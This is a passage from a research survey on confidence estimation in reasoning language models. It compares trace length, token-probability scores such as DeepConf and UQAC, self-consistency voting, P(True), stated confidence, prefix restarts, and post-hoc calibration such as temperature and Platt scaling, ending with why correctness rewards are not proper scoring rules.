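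Trace length again predicted correctness about as well as the token probabilities. Ranking Qwen's answers by the number of trace tokens gave an AUROC of 0.710 on POPE, which is better than trace entropy, and 0.708 on HallusionBench, which is worse. For 11 of the 34 false answers on POPE, the trace had lower entropy than the median trace behind a true "yes". A threshold strict enough to catch these errors would also reject more than half of the true "yes" answers.

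Singal also used the signals to filter answers. The Thinking model gave no clear answer to 22 percent of the POPE questions. Dropping those raised accuracy from 71.0 to 91.1 percent. Also dropping the fifth of the remaining answers with the longest traces raised it to 93.8 percent, with 62.7 percent of the questions still answered. The Instruct model, filtered by its answer entropy, reached 96.7 percent at almost the same coverage. On this easy task, the signals in the trace did not make up for reasoning having made the answer tokens less informative about correctness.

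### An audit of DeepConf against trace length

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tests whether DeepConf's score provides any information that trace length does not. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces only within the same problem, so that differences in difficulty could not help any score, and excluded traces that reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

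To remove the effect of trace length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the scores and from the log lengths of its traces. Mallappa then fitted a single line predicting score from log length and ranked the traces by their residuals.

| AUROC within a problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

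Trace length predicted correctness better than DeepConf's score on MATH-500 and practically as well on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the score performed at chance on both. Shorter smoothing windows helped on MATH-500, where the best window reached 0.684, but none that Mallappa tried did better than trace length on either dataset.

### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window average tends to be lower even when its overall confidence is the same. Suppose the window averages are independent and vary around the same mean in every trace, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of three will on average be 0.42 below the mean, and the lowest of twelve will be 0.81 below.

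How much this matters depends on how token confidence varies. Mallappa found that most of its variation lies in slow changes, close to the pattern that engineers call 1/*f* noise. Tokens in the same window therefore tend to have high or low confidence together, so averaging does not cancel the variation. If each token's value were independent of its neighbours, averaging 2,048 of them would divide the standard deviation by about 45 (the square root of 2,048), and the lowest window average would stay close to the mean however long the trace.

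Mallappa checked this by following single traces as they grew, so differences between traces could not explain the result. On MATH-500, the lowest window fell by 0.74 on average as the traces grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces, which keeps the values but destroys the drift, the fall shrank to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same mixture of slow and fast variation but no other structure, the fall was 1.10. Drift alone can therefore produce a fall at least as large as the real one.

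Consistent with this, lowest-window confidence had a rank correlation of −0.50 with length among correct MATH-500 traces, while mean confidence had only −0.08. On GSM8K, mean confidence also fell with length. Most GSM8K traces were shorter than one window, and for these the lowest-window confidence was the same as the mean.

A 2,048-token window also detects brief hesitation poorly. Confidence fell sharply at words like "wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. A dip of one standard deviation that lasts 50 tokens lowers a 2,048-token average by only about 0.02 standard deviations. The dips had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, but incorrect traces contained somewhat more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 on MATH-500.

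Even after the effect of length was removed, likelihoods fluctuated slightly more from token to token in wrong traces than in correct ones. A score based on this fluctuation had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both sets, but it was too weak to improve the vote.

### How far the audit reaches

The audit used one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison can only use problems that received both right and wrong answers, of which there were 31 on MATH-500 and 96 on GSM8K. With so few problems, the 95 percent interval for the advantage of length on MATH-500 is wide, from 0.019 to 0.257. Of the traces with an answer, 44 percent on MATH-500 and 75 percent on GSM8K were shorter than DeepConf's window, so the method often could not pick out a lowest window.

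Fu and colleagues worked with much longer traces. DeepSeek-8B used 401 million tokens to generate 512 traces for each of AIME 2025's 30 problems, or about 26,000 tokens per trace, against 3,761 in the audit's MATH-500 run. Longer traces have more windows, and so more chances for a low minimum. The length effect could therefore be just as strong there, but the audit can't show this because it tested a small model on easier problems. The argument also applies only to scores that take a minimum. Tail confidence always covers the last 2,048 tokens of a long trace, so if it depends on length, it must be for a different reason.

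In the audit, a perfect method of choosing among traces could have beaten majority voting on MATH-500 by only one problem in 200. Majority voting was right on 92.0 percent of the problems, and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5 percent. The gap was wider on GSM8K, at 91.0 and 98.0 percent, but no score gave a consistent gain on either dataset. For the same number of tokens, sampling fewer traces was at least as accurate as stopping the unconfident ones. With half the tokens needed for all 16 traces on MATH-500, it gave 90.0 percent accuracy, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4 percent.

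### Length as a confidence score

Among traces for the same question, a long trace is a bad sign because traces get longer when the model abandons a failed attempt and starts again. Models also often need more tokens to solve harder problems, but that is a difference between questions.

Devic and colleagues (2025) argued in *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the length of a trace is itself a useful signal of uncertainty. They found it about as useful as stated confidence across several models and datasets, and attributed part of the effect to high-entropy tokens, which occur where several continuations are plausible.

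This link complicates the audit's result. If uncertainty makes a model hesitate, and hesitation makes the trace longer, then removing the effect of length also removes some of what DeepConf is meant to detect. An AUROC at chance after the removal shows that the token probabilities added no information beyond length in this model, but not that hesitation is irrelevant. The practical lesson for anyone choosing a method is much the same, though, because counting tokens requires no access to probabilities.

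Length also has a weakness, because a model can produce a long trace by repeating itself, and repetition raises token likelihoods. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in the most confident traces of nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its confidence score was the average probability of the least likely tenth of the tokens in a trace. Padding a trace with repeated text inflates this score. If a 1,000-token trace gains another 1,000 tokens with probabilities near 1, the least likely tenth grows from 100 tokens to 200, and the added 100 are more likely than the original ones.

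The most confident tenth of Phi-4-Reasoning's traces often contained a short, correct solution followed by repetitive text. Their answers were right 79.3 percent of the time, the highest rate among the models' most confident traces. But when GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning from 0 to 100, these traces averaged 69.7, while the most confident half averaged 81.5. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average grade rose from 85.7 for the most confident half to 88.5 for the most confident tenth. Selecting traces by high likelihood therefore yields better reasoning in some models and worse reasoning in others, even where it yields right answers.

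This kind of padding can't raise DeepConf's lowest-window confidence, because later text never raises a minimum, but it can raise tail confidence, since a loop at the end of a trace can fill the whole tail window.

### Counting tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities

The same doubt applies to UQAC. A product of probabilities depends on their size and number, and Li and colleagues, in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested which of these produces UQAC's lower ECE. They kept the tokens that UQAC had selected but replaced each one's probability with the average for the whole trace. In a further test, they used a single constant for all of a model's traces on a given dataset, so that only the number of selected tokens could vary. Both replacements generally gave a lower ECE than UQAC itself in the Qwen2.5 models. UQAC's lower ECE therefore came from the number of tokens, and the probabilities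 of the particular tokens mostly raised it.

How the test sets were built explains much of this. Li, Liu and colleagues followed the UQAC paper's procedure. They discarded outputs without an extractable answer, then drew equal numbers of right and wrong ones, up to 500 of each. Half the answers in every test set are therefore right, however accurate the model is, which is why the ECE of the mean token probability stayed so steady.

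On such a set, any change that pulls the average score down towards 0.5 lowers ECE. If a typical token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.77 over 5 tokens and 0.49 over 14. A product over a dozen tokens can therefore look well calibrated because it is close to 0.5, even if it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues went on to look for tokens that are more worth counting. Their method, divergent-token confidence, has a smaller model from the same family read the trace and predict each next token. At every position, they measure the disagreement between the two models' predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. A token counts as divergent if the value exceeds a threshold, which they set for each model family on 100 training problems. For *m* divergent tokens,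 the confidence is

$$0.95-0.09\,m$$

down to a floor of 0.05 at ten or more. Three divergent tokens give 0.68. Another version raises the mean token probability of the trace to the power of *m* + 4.

The table gives averages over their eight models and four sets of mathematics problems.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 42.4% | 0.727 |
| UQAC | 30.8% | 0.616 |
| UQAC with the trace's mean probability | 23.6% | 0.667 |
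| Divergent-token count | 13.0% | 0.753 |
| Count combined with mean probability | 13.2% | 0.808 |
| Trained reward model | 18.1% | 0.904 |

The ECE of 13.0 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero on these sets. The AUROC is more informative and shows that divergent tokens carry information about correctness. Combining their count with the mean probability ranks answers better than either alone, so the probabilities add some information. UQAC's selected tokens, by contrast, rank answers worse than the plain average over the whole trace.

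On AIME 2025, the count of divergent tokens had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64 for the three Qwen2.5 models, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 for the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many traces on these hard problems probably have ten or more divergent tokens and so get the same minimum score. A longer trace also has more positions where two models can disagree, so the count may partly measure length, as the lowest window does.

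The reward model in the last row is a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade the steps of mathematical solutions. Its AUROC of 0.904 suggests that a trace contains far more evidence about whether its answer is correct than the token probabilities capture. A grader can detect an invalid step even when the model that wrote it assigned every token a high probability.

### Choosing a trace and judging an answer

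DeepConf and divergent-token confidence serve different purposes. DeepConf chooses among traces for one question, so it only needs to rank them. Its scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1. It sets a new threshold for each question, so a score that is high for one question may be low for another. Deciding whether to rely on a single answer requires a score that means the same thing across questions.

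A score that works for comparing answers across questions may not work for choosing among traces for the same question, and vice versa. Suppose every trace for an easy question is right and scores 0.95, while every trace for a hard question is wrong and scores 0.85. The AUROC across the two questions is 1, but the score can't help choose among the traces for either question. Both studies of UQAC pool answers to different questions when computing AUROC, so their results may partly reflect how hard the questions are. Mallappa compares traces within the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect those comparisons.

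A score can also rank the traces for each question perfectly without showing when all of them are wrong. In Mallappa's MATH-500 run, none of the 16 traces reached the right answer on 15 of the 200 problems. A filter like DeepConf's still finds a most confident trace for each of these problems, but that trace's answer is wrong.

A probability of correctness that holds across questions must also reflect how often the model is right. This is not visible on balanced test sets, where half of the answers are correct. Suppose 68 percent of traces with three divergent tokens lead to correct answers on such a set. By Bayes' rule, that figure falls to about 23 percent at an accuracy of 12.6 percent, which Qwen2.5-7B had on AIME 2024, and rises to about 95 percent at an accuracy of 89.2 percent, which Gemma3-27B had on MATH-500. The formula gives 0.68 in all three cases.

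## The view that confidence should be read from agreement or from a direct question

Some researchers hold that if a finished trace already determines its answer, a usable confidence score must come from something the trace does not determine. They compare the answer with the answers from other traces, ask the model whether the answer is correct, or measure the model's confidence before it starts to reason.

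In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B reasoned through each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. Even when a trace ended in a minority answer, its option letter typically beat the next-best letter by at least 20.4 in log-probability, which is odds of about 700 million to one. The disagreement with most other traces was therefore not visible in the answer token's likelihood, but it is visible when the answers are counted.

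### Agreement among traces

Agreement, which many papers call self-consistency, takes four steps:

1. Sample *K* traces for the same question independently, at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the answer from each trace, and treat equivalent forms such as "1/2" and "0.5" as one answer.
3. Take the most common answer, *â*.
4. Use the share of traces that ended in *â* as the confidence:

$$\mathrm{Agreement}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

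For an answer fixed in advance, this share is an unbiased but coarse estimate of the marginal answer probability at the chosen sampling settings. With ten traces and a marginal probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14. Choosing the most common answer after counting also biases its share slightly upward.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each of ten independent traces is right with probability 0.7. The binomial distribution gives the following:

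| Vote | Agreement | How often it happens | Majority answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 10.3% | 50.0% (tie split at random) |
| 6–4 | 0.6 | 23.7% | 84.5% |
| 7–3 | 0.7 | 27.6% | 96.7% |
| 8–2 | 0.8 | 23.5% | 99.4% |
| 9–1 or 10–0 | 0.9 or 1.0 | 14.9% | 99.9% |

Overall, the majority answer is right about 90 percent of the time, but agreement averages only 0.71, which is 19 points too low. Agreement measures how often single traces reach the majority answer, and voting removes much of their scattered error, so agreement isn't automatically calibrated for the majority answer.

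Agreement between sampled answers did well as a measure of confidence in tests on older models. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, sampled 40 outputs per question from eleven models on nine reasoning datasets. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. For LLaMA-70B, agreement scored 0.154 and the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities scored 0.252. For Olmo-7B, agreement scored 0.202 and the token probabilities scored 0.514, far worse than a constant 0.5. For GPT-4, agreement scored 0.119 and the better form of stated confidence scored 0.154. Three to five samples were enough for a notable improvement.

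Agreement does not measure how the losing votes are split. If the top answer has half the votes, agreement is 0.5 whether one rival has 49 percent or nine rivals share the other half equally. Lyu and colleagues also tried the gap between the vote shares of the top two answers, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. That gap did slightly better than agreement for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but agreement was best for most of the open models.

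### When every trace makes the same mistake

Sampling cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" in all ten traces, which gives an agreement of 1.0.

The two kinds of miscalibration can offset each other in the averages. Suppose 80 questions are like the one in the table and, on another 20, every trace gives the same wrong answer. Average agreement is 0.77 and the majority answer is right on 72 percent of questions, which looks fairly well calibrated. But about 22 questions have an agreement of 1.0, and the majority answer is right on only two of them.

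The results were similar on GPQA Diamond, where the most common answer in the highest-agreement group of questions was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6 percent for Llama-3-8B. Llama's most common answer was right more often in its lowest-agreement group. Bahuguna also found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama, although total accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points. When the right answer is in the minority, voting over enough traces is certain to fail, and this was true of many of these hard questions. Both models are small and answered at most about a third of the questions correctly, so this is close to a worst case.

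Larger models have the problem too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per question and found that 48 percent of the high-agreement results on GPQA Diamond were wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, identifies the model as GPT-4.1 but notes that students on a graduate course collected the samples without logging the exact model version. Althoubi also reports that shuffling the answer options cut majority accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

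In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all match the model's most likely answer and that answer is wrong. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54. The frequency of self-consistent errors is more worrying than these low figures, which follow largely from the definition, since an error that all 15 samples repeat cannot score below a correct answer on a measure of consistency.

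A different model can catch many self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

Reasoning makes a single model's errors more alike. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probability of a match was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. The difference was in the same direction when the comparison included only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

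Agreement therefore ranked answers slightly less well with reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. But it was still the strongest single signal Althoubi tested. Reasoning also made problems on which most answers were wrong 2.7 times less common. In Welch and colleagues' experiments, agreement mostly improved with reasoning.

The answer-token likelihood did much worse. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of six signals, and for Qwen3-8B the weight on the answer's log-probability was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. With reasoning on, a higher answer-token likelihood was therefore a mild sign of error, given the other signals. For Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes, so the evidence for a reversal comes from only one model.

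### Agreement and stated confidence together

Each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another long trace, so it matters how few samples are enough. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. After each answer, the models stated a confidence from 1 to 100. With several samples, the score was the average confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer. The table shows average AUROC.

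| | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 2 samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
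| Both, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. With two samples, it ranked answers better than either signal alone did with eight, using about a quarter of the compute.

Two samples either match or differ, so agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, and most comparisons between questions are ties, which stated confidence breaks. Averaging the two signals gives a matching pair 0.25 more than a differing pair with the same stated confidence. For example, an answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 scores 0.70 if the two traces disagree, while one with 0.6 scores 0.80 if they agree. The two signals were also least correlated when there were few samples, particularly in mathematics, so each added more to the other. Changing the exact weights in the average made little difference.

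Agreement did better than stated confidence on some tasks. On the AIME problems, two-sample agreement reached 0.826 and stated confidence 0.672, though there were only 60 problems. Agreement was also ahead on law questions. Del and colleagues measured only ranking, not calibration.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found no clear gain from averaging signals in a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet made eight, too few for this result to contradict the larger study. For four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. One of these errors was a false claim about the origin of the ambulance.

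### Restarting a trace partway

Another way to save tokens is to reuse part of a trace. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cuts each trace after 75 percent of its tokens, has the model write a new ending, and checks whether the answer is the same. This adds roughly a quarter to the number of tokens generated per trace.

Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the rates were 95.5 percent for right answers and 61.7 percent for wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, they were 66.0 percent for right answers and 22.3 percent for wrong ones.

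If an answer has an even chance of being right before this check, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 0.61 at the AIME rates and 0.75 at the science rates when the answer is repeated. When the answer changes, the chance drops to 0.11 and 0.30, respectively. On AIME, then, a changed answer is strong evidence of an error, while a repeated one is only weak evidence that the answer is right. This is to be expected if the model has often committed to its answer before the cut, as gpt-oss-20b typically had in experiments by Scalena and colleagues.

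Iwase and colleagues use the check to weight votes, giving an answer that returns up to eight times the weight of one that appears in only one of the two endings. They prove when this can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Let *π* be the share of traces that are right, and let *r<sub>C</sub>* and *r<sub>W</sub>* be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. With only two possible answers, a trace whose answer changes gives equal weight to both and cancels out. With enough traces, the right answer therefore wins if

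$$\pi\,r_C>(1-\pi)\,r_W,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}$$

At GPT-OSS-120B's rates on science questions, the threshold is about 0.25, compared with more than 0.5 for plain voting. However, right answers return less often on harder questions, so the benefit is smaller where it would be most useful.

The weighted vote reached 99 percent of plain voting's eventual gain with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The ratio is large because plain voting improves very slowly near that point. On AIME 2025, where Nemotron3-30B was already right 90 percent of the time with one trace, the weighted vote needed more tokens than plain voting. The method also fails if wrong answers are as stable as right ones. For Nemotron2-9B on the science problems, the return rates were 45.0 and 37.5 percent. The method requires a visible trace that the model can continue, which rules out most commercial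 systems.

Earlier, in *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) split a single trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", had the model finish the solution from the end of each segment, and took the most common answer. Across seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by up to 13 points on AIME 2024 (four problems out of 30) and 10 points on AIME 2025 (three out of 30), though in a few cases accuracy fell by one or two problems. The answers also varied less when the original answer was right, so their agreement might serve as a confidence score, but Hammoud and colleagues did not test its calibration.

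The fraction of these answers that match does not estimate the marginal answer probability, because the restarts share most of their text. If a trace has 20 segments and reaches its answer in the eighth, at least 13 of the 20 restarts will probably give that answer, whether it is right or wrong. The accuracy gains are also relative to a single trace, which takes far less compute. When Iwase and colleagues compared the method with majority voting using equal compute, they found no consistent improvement.

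### Asking whether the answer is correct

The direct question has two common forms. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, as Del and colleagues did in their experiments. They can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and take the probability of "A" as the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this second method in 2022 under the name P(True).

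P(True) is also a token likelihood, but of a judgement about the answer rather than the answer's own words. A trace that repeats "12" ten times makes "12" easier to predict without directly doing the same for "True". P(True) is probably only partly protected from repetition, though, because if the trace is still in the context and contains "yes, that is correct", the model can repeat that verdict just as it repeats an answer.

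The self-check can detect some errors that agreement cannot. On the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, depending on the model and dataset, while semantic entropy was near or below chance. P(True) did better on scattered errors than on these, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85. The models tested answered without long traces.

Results for reasoning models are mixed. Iwase and colleagues measured how well P(True) separated right from wrong traces for the same question. AUROC reached 0.72 for Nemotron2-9B on AIME 2025 but stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Ministral3-14B, it was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 across the five models.

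These figures are much lower than those of Del and colleagues, who compared answers to different questions. Stated confidence may separate easy questions from hard ones better than it separates good traces from bad ones, although the problems in the prefix-consistency experiments were also harder on average.

The confidence a model states also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, switching between equivalent prompts moved the stated confidence across a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9 percent of answers, even though the answers were held fixed. Del and colleagues compared six ways of eliciting a number, three of which had the model reread the whole trace in a separate pass. On mathematics, AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.74, and the best rereading method beat asking for a number with the answer by less than a point.

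Both forms of the question take little compute. Stating a number adds a few tokens, while P(True) needs one short extra request and access to token probabilities. If an interface returns token probabilities only when reasoning is off, a user could still run P(True) on a finished answer without the hidden trace.

### Confidence before reasoning

The model can also answer first without a trace, so it has no conclusion to copy. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used confidence in this direct answer to decide whether reasoning was worth the extra computation. If the confidence score was above a threshold, the direct answer was kept, and otherwise the model started again with reasoning.

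They compared four scores on seven datasets: the perplexity of the direct answer, the gap between the two most likely tokens, P(True) and stated confidence. They used a tenth of the data to choose the threshold that required the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning. The table shows which score saved the most reasoning for each model.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
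|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | Token gap | P(True) | P(True) |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy with the threshold | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Questions that still needed reasoning | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Tokens saved per question | 65 of 483 | 171 of 879 | 87 of 1,265 |

No score worked in every case. P(True) was often worse than choosing questions at random for GPT-OSS-20B, while the token gap and perplexity saved nothing for the Qwen models. Stated confidence saved almost nothing for any model. The share of tokens saved was also smaller than the share of questions answered directly, probably because the questions a model can safely answer directly are those with short traces.

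With a perfect rule, the model would have reasoned only when its direct answer was wrong, on 32 to 46 percent of questions. It would also have been 4 to 5 points more accurate than if it had always reasoned, because reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one.

A more basic limitation of the early likelihood is that it measures confidence in the direct answer, which the model may abandon once it reasons, rather than in the final answer. On GSM8K's word problems, direct answers were often wrong and reasoned answers mostly right, so low confidence beforehand was a good reason to start reasoning but gave little reason to distrust the result.

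## Whether rescaling or training can make the likelihood calibrated

A model may give its answers likelihoods of about 0.99 but get only 70 percent of them right. If the likelihoods still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a formula fitted to past answers could turn them into calibrated probabilities. Otherwise, no formula can help, and only further training of the model might. Both situations seem to occur. After reasoning, how well the likelihoods ranked right answers above wrong ones stayed well above chance in some text-only models but fell almost to chance for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MathVista.

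### Corrections that keep the order

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It is the same operation as the sampler's temperature, but the experimenter applies it to the scores of finished answers, so the answers themselves do not change. A score *s* between 0 and 1 becomes

$$s_T=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. The experimenter picks the *T* that minimises a loss, such as the Brier score, on answers whose correctness is known.

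Platt scaling replaces a score *x* with σ(*Ax* + *B*), and the offset *B* can shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses histogram binning alongside temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

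Temperature scaling a single score per answer keeps the scores in order, as does Platt scaling if *A* is positive, so AUROC and PRR stay the same. Isotonic regression can turn neighbouring scores into ties but never swaps them. Histogram binning can swap two bins if the lower one contains a larger share of right answers. Temperature scaling can also change the order of answers to different questions when it divides the logits of three or more options by *T*. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.60 against a single rival at 0.40, and another has 0.58 against two rivals at 0.21 each. At a *T* of 0.5, they become 0.69 and 0.79, which reverses their order.

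*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested temperature scaling on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered ECE for Gemma-31B and made less difference for Qwen2.5-72B. AUROC hardly changed for either model. No answers changed, because dividing two logits by the same positive number cannot reverse their order.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. They trained a model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check of correctness. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, the trained model stated confidences between 0.5 and 1.0. Rescaling with the best temperature *T*, about 47.9, squeezed this range into 0.50 to 0.62. It didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence,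 so the error rate for any given share of answers kept was the same as before.

Temperature scaling also cannot move a score across 0.5. If a model gives every answer a likelihood above 0.5 but is right on only 9 percent of the questions, as Qwen2.5-7B was on AIME 2025, temperature scaling leaves it overconfident at any *T*. Platt scaling can lower the scores to the right level because it includes an offset.

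### When every score lies between 0.99 and 1

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Both give half their answers a likelihood of 0.999 and the other half 0.99.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the answers at 0.999 | 90% | 70% |
| Right among the answers at 0.99 | 50% | 70% |
| ECE before correction | 29% | 29% |
| Best correction of 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
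| Best correction of 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ECE after correction | 0% | 0% |
| AUROC before and after | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Model A's likelihoods are on the wrong scale. They differ only slightly between answers that are right 90 percent of the time and answers that are right half the time. Platt scaling can correct this, mainly by subtracting about 4.4 from each log-odds value, because repeating the answer adds nearly the same amount to all of them. Temperature scaling alone does less well. The best *T* is about 5.7, which gives 0.77 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, leaving an ECE of 16 percent.

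Model B's likelihoods contain no information about which answers are correct, so the best correction gives every answer the model's average accuracy. This is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. The two models have equal ECE both before and after the correction.

Training can produce confidence that is nearly calibrated but barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state a calibrated confidence and got an ECE of 3 percent on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Yet the most confident tenth of the answers were right 48 percent of the time, and the most confident half 47 percent. Another training method, which rewarded ranking right answers above wrong ones, gave an ECE of 20 percent, but the most confident tenth were right 76 percent of the time and the most confident half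 55 percent.

A constant confidence also stops being calibrated when the accuracy changes. In one of the comparison runs by Finlay and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence before reasoning. On the mathematics problems it was trained for, ECE was 2.3 percent and AUROC was 0.508. On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, ECE was 19, 18 and 76 percent. The model answered 61, 62 and 5 percent of the questions in these three sets correctly, so stating 0.8 on every question would have produced almost exactly the same errors.

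Yaldiz and colleagues used part of the moderation data to fit corrections to the answer-token likelihoods of three Qwen3 models trained with RLVR. Before correction, these likelihoods were nearly all very close to 1. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 87.80 percent of the moderation items and had an ECE of 12.20 percent, exactly what it would have if every likelihood were 1. On the remaining items, isotonic regression lowered the three models' ECE from 10.7–12.2 percent to 4.1–4.9 percent. Platt scaling made no difference for Qwen3-8B.

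On XSTest, a different set of safe and unsafe prompts, the same corrections gave inconsistent results. Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 13.5 to 1.6 percent for Qwen3-8B but only from 12.2 to 11.0 percent for Qwen3-4B. Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on the moderation set would have given an ECE on XSTest of about 8, 1 and 3 percent for the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 10.9, 4.9 and 1.6 percent for the better of the two corrections. Yaldiz and colleagues report no ranking measure, so the low ECEs do not show that the likelihoods were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

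### Why a reward for correctness does not lower the likelihood

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the common form of RLVR, the model writes several outputs for each question, and a program gives each output a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens of outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those of outputs with below-average rewards less likely.

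Suppose that, given the question and the trace, one answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the only alternative has 0.3. If the model gives the first answer a likelihood of *π*, its expected reward is

$$0.7\,\pi+0.3\,(1-\pi)=0.3+0.4\,\pi$$

This increases up to *π* = 1. A logarithmic score would average 0.7 ln *π* + 0.3 ln(1 − *π*), which is highest at *π* = 0.7. Scores that are best on average when the stated probability equals the true one are called proper scoring rules. The logarithmic and Brier scores are proper, but the correctness reward is not. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the correctness reward also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer earns no less than an admission of ignorance.

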